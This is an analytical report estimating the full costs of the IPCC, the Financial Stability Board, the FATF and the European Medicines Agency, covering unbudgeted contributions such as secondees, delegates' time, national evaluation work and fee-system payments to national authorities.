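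Other donors did not fill the gap in 2025. Contributors other than the United States paid CHF 3.8 million in 2024, and total income in 2025 was also CHF 3.8 million. Unless an American payment arrived late in the year, the others gave almost exactly what they had in 2024. By contrast, in 2017, when the United States also paid nothing, contributions from everyone else nearly doubled, from CHF 2.4 million to CHF 4.6 million, although the 2017 figure includes some pledges payable in the following years.

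The fund covered the shortfall from its savings instead. Its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million at the start of 2025 to CHF 14.7 million a year later. The loss of American money accounts for less than half of that drop. If the United States had repeated its 2024 payment, the fund would still have spent about CHF 1.7 million more than it received.

American in-kind support is harder to trace. The annex for the first half of 2025 still lists the United States as a host of the data centre and of the support unit for the working group on limiting climate change. It also lists Malaysia and Germany as hosts for the same working group. The annex gives no staff numbers or values, so it doesn't show whether the American office was still operating or whether another country had taken over its work. Four other governments helped pay for the Malaysian unit, but that budget line also includes American money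 from 2023 and 2024.

Inside Climate News reported that about 50 American authors and reviewers were still taking part in the IPCC's work in the spring of 2026. If each gave 15% of their time, they would contribute the equivalent of seven or eight full-time staff, presumably at their employers' expense or their own. A government can therefore stop its cash contributions in a single budget year while much of the country's donated expert time continues.

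The IPCC's income for 2026 looks a little better than the warnings suggest. Its deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, said around the time of the mid-year Bonn climate meetings that only 19% of the approved 2026 budget had arrived, according to the Pacific news service PINA. That is about CHF 2.3 million, compared with CHF 1.2 million by the end of June 2025, but it is still far below the CHF 8.8 million the secretariat expects to spend.

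The secretariat projects that the fund will run out of cash by the end of 2028, before the current round of reports is finished, if contributions stay at their 2025 level and spending follows current plans. Its most severe savings option would reduce 2027 spending from CHF 9.8 million to CHF 3.1 million by holding every meeting online from that year and dropping editing, translation and printing for the new reports.

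The body-level cost would fall by less, because authors would still have to write the reports, which might even take them longer. Many of the authors whom Connors and colleagues surveyed said that their workload had grown when meetings moved online in 2020, though the pandemic itself was partly to blame. Authors from developing countries, whose travel the fund mainly exists to support, were also less likely to see any advantage in working online.

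## The Financial Stability Board, whose accounts include secondees but not free services

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators to look for weaknesses in the global financial system and agree on remedies. The G20 governments created it in April 2009, during the financial crisis. It has 70 member institutions. Its secretariat of up to 40 people works in Basel at the offices of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks.

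Unlike the IPCC's budget papers, the FSB's accounts include the cost of everyone in the secretariat, including secondees, whoever pays them. The cost of the national officials who attend FSB meetings still has to be estimated.

### How the FSB prices its staff

PwC's *Report of the auditor to the Plenary on the financial statements 2025/2026* (2026) contains the accounts for the year to 31 March 2026. The FSB spent CHF 15.211 million: 13.806 million on staff and 1.405 million on travel, meetings and other administrative costs. It has no revenue, assets or liabilities of its own. The BIS and a few other members cover its costs, and the FSB records what they provide both as a contribution and as an expense, so the two totals always match.

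The BIS contributed CHF 14.932 million and funded an average of 36.8 people. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority contributed the other CHF 0.279 million, for an average of 1.2 people.

The FSB values staff at their actual cost when that figure is available, as it is for everyone the BIS funds. If the actual cost of someone lent by another organisation is not available, the FSB uses an average for professionals in similar posts. Its staff costs include pension contributions and insurance as well as salary, so they are more complete than the academic salaries that IPBES uses.

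The accounts do not show whether the average is based on the lender's pay scale or the BIS's. Using the lender's scale would make the estimate close to what the lender spent, while using the BIS's would make it a replacement cost.

PwC concluded that the accounts give a true and fair view. This is encouraging, because the UN refugee agency had told ITU that it was hard to find a method of valuing free services that would pass an audit. But the FSB's accounts are an easy test, because seconded staff made up less than 2% of its spending. An auditor would probably examine the method more closely if they made up half.

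### Why the two costs per head differ

Dividing each contribution by its headcount gives about CHF 406,000 per person for the BIS and CHF 233,000 for the other organisations. The BIS figure is 75% higher, but it includes several costs that the other probably doesn't, so the gap doesn't measure how much more a BIS employee costs than a secondee.

The administrative costs of CHF 1.405 million, for travel, meetings, IT and the audit, serve the whole secretariat, but the BIS appears to pay nearly all of them. BIS salaries are exempt from Swiss income tax, but US citizens and green card holders still owe US tax on them, which the BIS reimburses. That cost CHF 1.603 million in the latest year, up from CHF 0.453 million the year before. A separate adjustment for future tax on pensions reduced spending by CHF 0.703 million, after adding CHF 0.349 million a year earlier. Neither tax item reflects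 a change in the amount of work done.

The headcount also needs correcting. An average of 1.4 FTE came from a BIS graduate programme, and the accounts include their cost but leave them out of the 36.8. Assuming that the BIS paid all the administrative costs, the corrected figure in millions of francs is:

(14.932 − 1.405 − 1.603 + 0.703) ÷ (36.8 + 1.4) = 0.331

The previous year's accounts, in PwC's *Report of the auditor to the Plenary on the financial statements 2024/2025* (2025), allow the same calculation for two earlier years.

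| Year to 31 March | BIS contribution per head | BIS staff per head, corrected | Other organisations, per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CHF 375,000 | CHF 321,000 | CHF 241,000 |
| 2025 | CHF 400,000 | CHF 334,000 | CHF 250,000 |
| 2026 | CHF 406,000 | CHF 331,000 | CHF 233,000 |

The corrections remove a little over two-fifths of the gap in 2026 and turn a small rise in the cost of BIS staff since 2025 into a small fall. Several things could explain the remaining difference of about CHF 98,000. The staff on BIS terms probably include most of the senior managers, and some have expatriate contracts that pay for their move home. The secondees may also be more junior.

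The Board averaged only 1.2 secondees over the year, so one person's grade largely determines the average cost per secondee. Dividing by the year-end count of 1.0 instead would raise that cost from CHF 233,000 to CHF 279,000.

This makes little difference to the FSB's total. Pricing the 1.2 secondees at the corrected BIS rate would add about CHF 118,000, or less than 1% of spending. It matters more for anyone who uses one of these figures to price staff elsewhere. The corrected BIS rate is a fair guide to the cost of filling a post in Basel, but it is more than twice the $180,600 that IPBES's accounts give for an experienced UN officer, so the cost of replacing a secondee depends heavily on which international employer hires the replacement.

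### Two meanings of secondment

The FSB's web page *Organisational Structure and Governance* describes a majority of the secretariat's 40 members as "on secondment from FSB member authorities". In the accounts, "secondees" are only the small number who keep their contracts with the organisation that lent them. Most of the staff come from member authorities but sign contracts with the BIS and receive BIS salaries.

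Someone who knew only the website could easily count the secondees twice. A majority of 40 is at least 21 people. Adding 21 people at CHF 233,000 each to the FSB's spending would raise the total by CHF 4.9 million, or almost a third, although the BIS's contribution already covers most of them and the other organisations' contributions cover the rest.

Even the true secondees should not be added to the FSB's body-level cost, because the CHF 15.211 million already includes their CHF 0.279 million. At IPBES, by contrast, the trust fund's spending did not include the officer lent by UNEP, so the officer's cost had to be added. The analyst cannot tell from a headcount of secondees which treatment is right and has to check what the expense line contains.

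A home authority may still bear some cost when an official leaves for a BIS contract. It might have to train a replacement or do without one for a while. The accounts do not measure any such opportunity cost.

The contract also affects the trend in spending. The average number of lent staff fell from 3.0 in the year to March 2024 to 1.2 two years later. If the BIS hired someone on its own terms to do a departing secondee's work, the FSB's spending would probably rise, because BIS staff cost more per head. At the 2026 rates, the increase would be about CHF 98,000. At a body that left secondees out of its accounts, the same change would add the new employee's whole salary to the headline budget.

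### What the BIS and the Chair give free

The BIS also provides free office space, meeting rooms, equipment, IT, personnel services, accounting and general administration. The FSB lists these services in its accounts but assigns them no monetary value. It follows the International Financial Reporting Standards, which companies also use, so the new public-sector rules on below-market leases do not apply to it.

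The accounts don't give the floor area or staff hours needed to estimate the cost of the free services. Purely as an illustration, if these services were worth 10–20% of the secretariat's staff costs, they would add CHF 1.4–2.8 million a year. Even with better data, an analyst would have to avoid double counting, because the CHF 1.405 million of administrative spending already includes meeting costs and outside IT services.

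The current hosting agreement runs to January 2028 and renews for five years at a time unless either side gives at least a year's notice. If it ended, the FSB would need to find another host or pay for all of this itself.

The Chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England. The FSB does not pay him and puts no value on his time. If he gave it one day a week and two Bank of England advisers supported him full time, their work would amount to 2.2 FTE. Those numbers are guesses, but the advisers account for most of the total, and advisers to other senior people on FSB committees are also likely to contribute more time than the people they support.

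### Estimating the time of committee members

The Plenary, which represents all members, makes the FSB's decisions. It has 73 seats, of which Russia's three are unused because the Russian authorities have agreed not to attend. The FSB (2026) records in its annual financial report four Plenary meetings and four meetings of the Steering Committee, which guides the work between Plenary meetings. Half of each were online. Six regional groups, which bring in authorities from about 70 other jurisdictions, held ten in-person meetings in total.

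The report does not give the number of times the four Standing Committees met. These committees respectively assess risks, develop policy, monitor how members carry it out and oversee the budget. The FSB's *Organisation Chart* (2025) also shows a Resolution Steering Group, which works on how authorities can wind up failing financial firms. The estimate below assumes that each of these five groups met four times, the minimum set for the Steering Committee in the FSB's procedural guidelines (2021).

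Those guidelines recommend no more than 20–25 members for a Standing Committee. But the FSB's *Members of Standing Committee on Standards Implementation* lists about 35 people who can currently take part, so using that range would make the estimate too low. The table uses 35 people for each of the larger committees and 10 for the budget committee.

| Group | Members | Meetings | Attendances | Known from FSB records |
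|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | 70 | 4 | 280 | Members and meetings |
| Steering Committee | 35 | 4 | 140 | Meetings |
| Three larger Standing Committees and the resolution group | 35 each | 4 each | 560 | Members of one committee |
| Budget committee | 10 | 4 | 40 | Neither |
| Regional groups | 25 at each meeting | 10 in all | 250 | Meetings |
| **Total** | | | **1,270** | |

Attending a meeting takes more staff time than the meeting itself. Members receive Plenary papers at least eight weekdays ahead and Standing Committee papers at least five, and their staff presumably read them and write briefings. A Standing Committee member may also bring a colleague. Mondo Visione (2025) listed the November 2025 Plenary and a forum for emerging economies together as a two-day event, and most attendees would have had to travel to it.

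The low estimate allows three working days per attendance, enough for one person to join an online meeting after two days of staff preparation. The middle estimate allows six days, and the high estimate allows ten, enough for two people to be away for three days each, plus four days of preparation.

Working groups are harder to count because they are temporary and the FSB does not publish a full list. *Promoting global financial stability*, the FSB's annual report for 2025, released in March 2026, lists 17 reports published from April 2025 to February 2026. One group may have written several of these, other groups may have published nothing that year, and the secretariat may have written some largely by itself. The estimate therefore assumes 10 to 25 active groups. Group sizes and shares of time are also assumptions, and a working year is 220 days.

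| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days per attendance | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| FTE for the 1,270 attendances | 17 | 35 | 58 |
| Active working groups | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Members per group | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Share of each member's year | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| FTE for working groups | 8 | 30 | 94 |
| **Total FTE, rounded** | **25** | **65** | **150** |
| Cost at CHF 120,000 per FTE | CHF 3.0m | CHF 7.8m | CHF 18.0m |
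| Cost at CHF 233,000 per FTE | CHF 5.8m | CHF 15.1m | CHF 35.0m |

The higher price is the cost of the FSB's own secondees. It is probably too high for the average participant, because many come from countries where officials' salaries are much lower than at the IMF or in Hong Kong. The lower price is an illustrative figure for a national official, including employment costs. A central bank governor costs far more than either figure, but most of the hours probably come from less senior staff.

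In the middle case, national officials and other members' staff contribute the equivalent of 65 full-time people, compared with 38 in the secretariat. The low case uses all the low assumptions and the high case all the high ones, so the true figure is unlikely to be at either end. Still, the range is sixfold, and most of it comes from the working groups.

Counting seats instead of people may overstate the work. Toshiyuki Miyoshi, for example, appears twice on the standards committee's list, for Japan's Financial Services Agency and for the international body of insurance supervisors. The count of about 35 includes him only once, but many other committee members also sit in the Plenary. An official who has read a paper for one meeting doesn't have to start again for the next.

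The committee estimate is also too low because it includes no fares and no separate time for written comments. Members comment on drafts between meetings, usually over at least eight weekdays. The accounts have a line for staff travel but none for members' travel, so members presumably pay for their own. At the CHF 4,000 per journey that the IPCC allows, 210 in-person attendances at the Plenary and Steering Committee would have cost up to CHF 840,000.

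The committee on vulnerabilities also draws on the work members do outside the meetings to monitor their own financial systems, but central banks would do most of this without the FSB, so little of it is additional cost. The time that Spanish and Dutch officials spent on the FSB's 2025 reviews of their countries does belong in the system-wide cost, but the estimate leaves it out.

The FSB could narrow the range without much effort. Its procedural guidelines provide for an internal website that lists current work streams and the members of every committee and working group. Publishing the number and size of the groups would replace two of the assumptions, and a short survey of members could replace the assumed share of time.

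Until then, the middle estimate of members' time and the illustrative value of the BIS's free services bring the FSB's body-level cost to about CHF 24–33 million, or 1.6 to 2.2 times its spending. The low and high cases widen the range to CHF 20–53 million.

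## The Financial Action Task Force, whose country evaluations are staffed and prepared nationally

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards for preventing money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The G7 governments founded it in 1989. It now has 40 members: 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. A secretariat in Paris organises its work.

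The FATF uses mutual evaluations to check whether its members follow its standards. In each one, officials from several countries assess another country's laws and how well its authorities apply them. The assessors stay on their home employers' payrolls, and the country under evaluation has to assemble the evidence. The FATF's budget pays for the secretariat's part but for little of the other work.

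### What the budget contains

*GAFI Reporte anual 2024-2025* (Gómez Muñoz, 2026) summarizes the FATF's latest annual report for Mexico's institute of public accountants. It lists budget items for the 2025 fiscal year that add up to €15.4 million, of which €11.4 million is for staff. The secretariat has 86 people. The table adds figures for earlier years from the FATF's own annual reports.

| Fiscal year | Total budget | Staff costs | Travel | Staff | Of whom seconded or loaned |
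|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €12.88m | €9.35m | €1.05m | | |
| 2023 | €14.08m | €9.85m | €1.32m | 68 | 8 |
| 2024 | €14.33m | €10.45m | €1.04m | 68 | 8 |
| 2025 | €15.45m | €11.36m | €1.09m | 86 | Not given |

Older figures still circulate. AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* gives €9.35 million in salaries and 71 staff, including secondees. The budget and salary figures match the 2022 fiscal year in the FATF's annual report for 2022–23, so they are correct but three years behind the latest budget. The same annual report counts 68 staff in mid-2023, after eight people had joined and nine had left, which implies 69 a year earlier. The figure of 71 may come from another date.

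It is less clear whether the budget includes secondees' pay. Neither the 2022–23 annual report nor the 2023–24 one (FATF, 2025) states who pays the eight seconded or loaned staff. The budget line is called "salaries and indemnities", which could include an allowance for secondees even if their home employers pay their salaries. The 2024 staff costs average about €154,000 each across all 68 people, or €174,000 across the 60 who were not on loan. Either would be plausible for an international employer in Paris.

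The 2025 figures suggest that governments pay for at least some of the staff. Headcount rose by 26%, but staff costs by only 9%. At €154,000 each, 86 people would have cost €13.2 million, or €1.9 million more than budgeted. Staff lent by governments would explain the gap, but so would junior recruits or people who arrived late in the year. The estimate below therefore allows for between zero and 26 unpaid secondees, the upper figure being the earlier eight plus all 18 additional staff.

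The FATF's host, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), charges for its services, whereas the BIS gives the FSB its offices and payroll work free. The FATF's 2025 budget includes €956,300 for OECD overheads and a further €839,700 for operating costs that include office rent. The charge may not cover everything the OECD provides, but adding a full estimate for host services to the budget would count much of their cost twice.

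The budget also includes voluntary contributions that some members make for specific projects. These came to 34% of the total in 2023–24, or about €4.9 million. The FATF already counts this money, so it does not belong among the in-kind contributions. The Korean government and the city of Busan support the FATF's training institute there, but the annual reports don't show how much of that support is cash and how much is premises or staff.

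### Who pays at each step of an evaluation

The current round of evaluations began in 2024 under procedures that the FATF (2024) updated that October. The FATF amended them again in December 2025, according to PwC's *2022 Procedures for the FATF AML/CFT/CPF Mutual Evaluations, Follow-Up and ICRG*.

An evaluation starts with the assessed country's written account of its laws. Under the 2024 procedures, this is due about 15 months before the Plenary, the meeting of all members, discusses the finished report. The country must also show that its laws work in practice. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, an introduction to the process, explains that members deem a country compliant only if it can prove this to them. Ministries, police, prosecutors and supervisors may therefore spend months collecting statistics and case files at the country's expense.

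Other governments supply the assessors. FATF members commit to making experts and assessors available, and the procedures include a section on members' minimum contributions. A team has five or six experts from different disciplines, according to *Mutual Evaluation Report [MER] Process*, an e-learning page with no named author. Assessors also need training, and 1,320 people qualified between 2013 and mid-2023. If the training took a week, their employers gave the equivalent of about three full-time staff a year for training alone.

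During the visit, the assessors question officials and business representatives. Assessors visited Italy in June and July 2025, and the FATF published the report on 23 April 2026, according to *Italy's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (FATF, 2026). Between the visit and publication, assessors usually have to settle the draft with the country, deal with reviewers' comments and defend the text before the Plenary.

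The annual reports don't list who pays for the assessors' travel, but their employers probably pay for most of it. The 2023–24 travel budget was €1.04 million for a year with 230 missions, or about €4,500 per mission. That would cover one person on a long trip, but not five or six assessors staying for weeks. Because this figure is an average, the FATF may still have paid for some of the assessors' travel.

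| Step | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Officials of the assessed state | Assessed state |
| Review of laws, and planning of the visit | Assessors and secretariat | Assessors' employers and FATF budget |
| Visit | Assessors, secretariat, local officials and firms | Each pays its own staff; assessors' employers probably pay their travel |
| Drafting and review | Secretariat, assessors and outside reviewers | FATF budget and home employers |
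| Plenary | National delegations and secretariat | Delegations' governments; FATF budget for meeting costs |
| Follow-up | Assessed state, experts from other countries and secretariat | Assessed state, experts' employers and FATF budget |

Follow-up can last longer than the evaluation. AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle* describes a six-year cycle in which countries have three years to correct key deficiencies or face possible public identification. Writing progress reports is part of the cost of the evaluation, but hiring more investigators to correct a deficiency is not, so the estimate below leaves it out.

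### A low and a high estimate

The FATF's annual reports don't give the cost of an individual evaluation, so an estimate has to start from the number of people involved and the weeks they work. The table values a year of one person's work at €80,000 in the low case and €130,000 in the high case, including employment costs, with 44 working weeks in a year. The team sizes come from the e-learning page, and the other quantities are assumptions.

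| Work on one evaluation | Low assumption | Cost | High assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed state's core team | 3 people for 15 months | €0.30m | 8 people for 2 years | €2.08m |
| Its other officials | 50 people, 2 weeks each | €0.18m | 150 people, 5 weeks each | €2.22m |
| Assessors | 5 people, 10 weeks each | €0.09m | 6 people, 25 weeks each | €0.44m |
| Reviewers | 3 people, 2 weeks each | €0.01m | 3 people, 4 weeks each | €0.04m |
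| Assessors' travel | 15 trips at €2,500 | €0.04m | 18 trips at €5,000 | €0.09m |
| Firms' time with assessors | 20 firms, 5 days each | €0.04m | 60 firms, 10 days each | €0.35m |
| Follow-up reports | 3 months a year for 3 years | €0.06m | 1 person for 3 years | €0.39m |
| **Total** | | **€0.72m** | | **€5.61m** |

In both cases the assessed state bears at least three-quarters of the cost, and the assessors' time makes up only about a tenth. Recording assessors' hours would therefore do little to narrow the range. The total depends much more on how many officials work on the country's submission and for how long, which a finance ministry could find in its own staff records. A country with a large financial sector and several layers of government is likely to be nearer the high case.

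The secretariat's work is an additional cost. About a third of its missions in 2023–24 supported evaluations. If the same share of the 2025 budget went to evaluations, the cost would be about €5 million a year, adding roughly €0.6–0.8 million to each one. This estimate is crude, because staff in Paris also review the regional bodies' reports.

The Plenary meets three times a year and normally discusses two or three evaluations at each meeting, or six to nine a year. In June 2026 it adopted two, on Canada and Türkiye (FATF, 2026). At six a year, a six-year cycle would cover 36 of the 37 countries and territories whose membership is not suspended. Six evaluations at the low price would cost national authorities and firms €4.3 million, and nine at the high price would cost €50.5 million.

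The IMF and the World Bank lead some assessments of FATF members. The amount they spend on one would be a useful comparison because their staff are salaried, so the figure should include the work that national assessors otherwise do for free. It would still leave out the cost of the assessed state's preparation.

For now, the FATF's staff costs give a rough estimate of the cost of replacing national assessors. Six to nine teams need the equivalent of 7 to 31 full-time assessors. At €174,000 each, employing them would cost €1.2–5.3 million a year. Even at the upper end, the FATF could hire all its assessors by increasing its budget by about a third. But it would lose some of the benefit of peer review, since a prosecutor who assesses another country brings home knowledge of how its system works.

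### Keeping the regional bodies separate

These figures exclude most of the world's evaluations. Nine regional bodies assess countries that are not FATF members, using the same standards. They carried out 80% of all evaluations in the previous round and published 18 in 2022–23, including two conducted jointly with the FATF.

These bodies have their own secretariats and budgets. GIABA (2026), the West African body, states in its procedures that its resources are one of the main limits on how many evaluations it can carry out each year. Its ministerial committee and the authorities of the regional bloc ECOWAS are responsible for providing those resources. The APG, the body for Asia and the Pacific, reports its finances in its annual report. A global total would need to list all nine budgets separately, minus any money the FATF or its members pass on to them.

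Applying the same national costs to 18 evaluations gives €13–101 million a year, excluding the regional secretariats' spending. The lower end is probably closer to the true cost, and may be too high, because the 18 included Gambia, Grenada, Suriname and Togo. Small states have fewer agencies to question, and many of their officials earn far less than €80,000. The work may still be a greater burden there if the official who writes the submission also supervises the banks.

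The regional and global totals overlap in two places. FATF members lent 24 assessors and 18 reviewers to regional evaluations in 2022–23, so their governments may already count this time as a contribution to the FATF. The FATF secretariat also reviewed 24 regional draft reports that year, and its budget already covers that work.

### What would have happened anyway

Some of the national work around an evaluation would happen anyway, so its cost is not additional. A state might assess its money-laundering risks for its own purposes, for example to decide where to send investigators, so the estimate leaves out national risk assessments. It includes answering assessors' questions, which a ministry would not otherwise have to do, and collecting statistics, some of which a well-run ministry would want anyway. A reasonable range for the additional share of the assessed state's and firms' costs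 in the table is 50% to 90%.

An evaluation can also save work elsewhere. The IMF and the World Bank review countries' financial systems and want up-to-date findings on money laundering. Under the procedures, they can use the key findings of a recent mutual evaluation. Without one, they might have to do more of the work themselves and send the country many of the same questions. The hours spent on the FATF's evaluation would then overstate its net additional cost.

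Banks' compliance costs are much larger. A bank checks its customers' identities every working day because national law requires it, and it would continue to do so if the FATF cancelled the next evaluation. The evaluation adds only the few days that a compliance officer spends preparing for the assessors and meeting them. On this view, the evaluation's cost includes those days but not the identity checks, which are a cost of the rules. The same distinction arises with nuclear operators and the IAEA.

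A serious argument against drawing the line there is that the rules follow international standards that the FATF itself writes, and evaluations exist partly to make governments apply them. The procedures list "sufficient peer pressure and accountability" among the purposes of follow-up. There is some evidence that the pressure works. Gómez Muñoz quotes the head of Germany's financial intelligence unit, Daniel Thelesklaf, as saying that the frank analysis in his country's evaluation was giving him the impetus and political support to make necessary changes. The same summary reports that 11 countries strengthened investigations and prosecutions in 2024–25 under the FATF's enhanced monitoring, and that 15 improved supervision and the private sector's application of the rules.

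Some of that spending would probably not have occurred without the FATF, so it should count under a strict definition of system-wide cost, and it matters when deciding whether the international campaign against money laundering is worth its cost. But governments also have their own reasons to pursue fraud and terrorist financing, and nobody can observe what their laws would look like without the FATF. The practical answer is to report the cost of applying the standards separately, next to the benefits of less crime. Adding it to the cost of evaluations would make the FATF look most expensive where governments took its advice most seriously, which is also the problem with IPBES's "catalysed" spending.

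The FATF's body-level cost also includes the time of the officials who attend its meetings. In 2022–23, 1,972 delegates attended its three Plenaries and 21 working group meetings. Attendance extends well beyond the members, with 146 jurisdictions taking part in person in 2024–25, according to NGM's *About the FATF*. If each of the 1,972 attendances took one to two weeks, including preparation, the delegates' time was equivalent to 45 to 90 full-time staff. Assessors who present their report to the Plenary may be counted both here and in the assessors' line, but the overlap is small.

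| One year, in millions of euros | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Headline budget, 2025 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Secondees outside the budget | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Assessors and reviewers, including travel | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Delegates' time | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| **Body-level cost** | **19.9** | **35.6** |
| Additional work by assessed states and firms | 1.7 | 40.8 |
| **System-wide cost, without the regional bodies** | **21.6** | **76.4** |

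The figures are rounded and leave out delegates' fares. The body-level cost is 1.3 to 2.3 times the headline budget, a fairly narrow range for an estimate with so many assumptions. The system-wide cost is 1.4 to 4.9 times the headline budget, and nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from national preparation. If each country recorded the staff time it spent on its next evaluation, the FATF could replace the weakest numbers in the table within one six-year cycle.

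## The European Medicines Agency, which measured the time of national authorities

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines that companies want to sell throughout the European Union (EU). It relies on national medicines authorities for much of the scientific work. Seven committees of experts appointed by the member states issue the agency's opinions. For each application, a committee chooses one of its members, and often a second, to lead the assessment. These members' national authorities supply the staff who study the company's data and draft the report. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then decides whether to authorise the medicine.

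The agency pays for this work out of the fees it charges companies. Under the rules in force when the European Commission studied the system, each of the two lead authorities received a quarter of the full fee for most procedures. They also shared 30% of the yearly fee for keeping a medicine on the market. The Commission's *Evaluation of the European Medicines Agency’s fee system* (2019) puts these payments at €114.7 million in 2017, when the agency's revenue was €317.4 million. The agency's budget therefore already includes much of the national work, and only the unpaid part needs to be added to find the full cost.

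Fixed percentages are fair only if they roughly match the work, and for more than twenty years nobody had checked whether they did. The law required any review of the fees to take account of national authorities' costs, but the European Commission's *Evaluation Roadmap* acknowledged that no report had yet done so. The EU's auditors had repeatedly asked for payments based on real costs. Fee payers also had an interest in this. According to a document in the Austrian Parliament's records, many respondents to a consultation on the EU's planned separate fees for safety monitoring wanted them based on the time that assessments took.

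### Recording the hours

In March 2014 the agency's Management Board, on which every member state has a seat, set up a steering group to collect working hours from the agency and the national authorities. Participation was voluntary. Everyone used the same list of activities, but how long they recorded their hours depended on the activity.

| Activity | Recording period |
|---|---|
| Scientific advice to developers of human medicines | February–June 2015 |
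| Applications to market new human medicines | January–September 2016 |
| Minor changes to human medicines that need approval | July 2016 |
| Plans for testing medicines in children | March–September 2016 |
| Manufacturing inspections | February–October 2016 |
| Working parties | April–July 2016 |
| Scientific committees | September–October 2016 |

Assessors recorded large applications in phases, so presumably nobody had to follow one from start to finish. Committee members recorded the time they spent on travel, preparation and debriefing as well as in meetings, along with the help they received from colleagues at home. These hours had to be guessed for the FSB's committees. Members who were leading an assessment recorded the time spent discussing it under that assessment instead, which avoided counting it twice.

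The research institute RAND Europe then asked all 47 national authorities for their costs in 2016. Thirty authorities from 23 member states replied, and 29 of the replies were usable. Those 29 authorities were only 62% of the total, but they had carried out 95% of the work on procedures. RAND Europe scaled their figures up to cover the rest.

### Turning hours into euros

Each authority declared its spending on staff and other items, split between work for the agency and everything else. It separately listed overheads, which were costs it could not assign to a particular activity. RAND Europe allocated part of these overheads to the agency's work and calculated one hourly cost for scientific staff and another for administrative staff. These hourly costs therefore included far more than salary, unlike the value IPBES assigns to its experts' time.

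*Study for the Evaluation of the EMA Fee System* (Dunkerley, Smith and Sussex, 2019) describes a model that multiplied these hourly costs by the average time for each procedure. The model gave more weight to the authorities that did the procedure most often. For example, if one authority costs €120 an hour and handles two of four applications, while two others cost €80 and €60 and handle one each, the weighted average is €95 an hour and the unweighted average is €87.

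The slides in the European Commission's *Methodological aspects of the study supporting the impact assessment* (2023) show average hours for three anonymised procedures.

| Average hours | Agency | Lead authority | Second authority | National share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure 1 | 59.9 | 28.7 | 24.7 | 47% |
| Procedure 2 | 74.1 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 52% |
| Procedure 3 | 79.6 | 61.8 | 57.0 | 60% |

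Support staff accounted for about 40–50% of the agency's hours, compared with 10% or less of the national hours. Counting hours alone would therefore probably understate the national share of the cost. At the invented rate of €95 an hour, the 118.8 national hours on the last procedure would cost about €11,300.

The European Commission also reported multiplying national hourly costs by 1.2, because authorities tend to assign more senior staff to the agency's work. That would raise the cost in the example to €13,500. The adjustment is plausible, but it adds a fifth to a cost based on recorded hours.

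### What the work cost and who paid for it

The evaluation combined the results into a "typical year", which assumes that procedures start, finish and receive payment in the same year.

| Typical year, millions of euros | National authorities | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of procedures | 87.3 | 81.6 |
| Cost of other activities | 52.5 | 87.3 |
| **Total, without national committee time** | **139.8** | **168.9** |
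| Income from procedures | 92.1 | 103.7 |

National work cost at least 83% as much as the agency's own work. For procedures alone, it cost slightly more. The €87.3 million figure appears twice by coincidence. The €139.8 million does not include national committee time.

The €52.5 million for other national activities is much less certain than the cost of procedures. RAND Europe calculated it by subtracting the cost of procedures and committee time from the total that authorities declared for all their work for the agency. The remainder included databases, training and drafting guidelines, but authorities had described these activities so differently that the Commission could not check them. Any error in the subtracted costs also shifts the remainder in the opposite direction. For example, if the €87.3 million for procedures includes the 1.2 factor, removing it would lower that figure to about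 €73 million and raise the remainder by a similar amount.

For procedures as a whole, payments to national authorities slightly exceeded costs. Individual fees were often far from the cost of the work, as the next table shows. The costs in the table cover both the agency's work and that of the national authorities.

| Procedure | Average full fee | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| New human medicine | €243,500 | €442,400 |
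| Major change to a human medicine | €72,600 | €18,100 |
| New veterinary medicine | €137,100 | €215,800 |

Fees for a new human medicine covered little more than half the cost of assessing it, while the fee for a major change to an existing one was four times the cost. Companies with medicines already on the market were in effect subsidising new applications. National authorities were paid less for inspections than they spent on them, whereas fees for scientific advice covered their costs but not all of the agency's. Payments for veterinary procedures covered less than 70% of national costs, and the authorities' share of the yearly fees made up the difference.

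National authorities received nothing for assessing companies' plans to test medicines in children or for deciding whether a medicine qualified for rare-disease support, and the agency charged no fee for either. The agency also did not pay for committee time outside procedures or for the colleague who checks the lead assessors' work on a new medicine.

The European Commission found that payments covered all the procedural costs and almost half of the other declared costs. That leaves at least €26 million a year that national authorities said they spent without reimbursement, plus committee time. If all of it was really for the agency, it would add about 8% to the agency's 2017 revenue. This is much less than at IPBES, mainly because the agency already pays for most of the work.

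The totals also hide large differences between authorities. Only five of the 29 received enough to cover everything they had declared. Three of those interviewed said they would prefer to do less unpaid work or might have to. However, an earlier review in 2010 reported that authorities considered their involvement worthwhile because of the scientific interest and the chance to exchange experience.

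### From the evaluation to the 2024 regulation

The European Commission concluded that the fee system was generally efficient and effective but needed to become more flexible and sustainable. In December 2022 it proposed a new law. *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)721* (2022) lists the problems the law was meant to solve, including fees and payments to national authorities that did not match costs, and procedures for which the authorities were paid nothing.

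For this proposal the Commission kept the recorded hours and collected no new cost data from national authorities. It assumed that costs had risen since 2016 by 5% a year for labour and 2% a year for other items. Modelled labour costs were therefore 48% higher by 2024, compared with 27% if the rate had been 3%, so the choice of rate mattered about as much as the 1.2 factor. The Commission removed British pay after the United Kingdom left the EU, but kept the hours that British authorities had recorded because the samples were already small.

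The hours then mattered less to the total. In the model's first version, national authorities would have received €135.0 million in 2024 under three of the four reform options, about €25 million less than under the existing rules. After consulting the authorities and others, the Commission raised the figure to €167.7 million, the same as its revised projection for the existing rules. In one of these options, payments for procedures fell from €117.8 million to €108.4 million, while payments from yearly fees rose from €17.2 million to €59.3 million, with the increase going to activities that nobody had timed.

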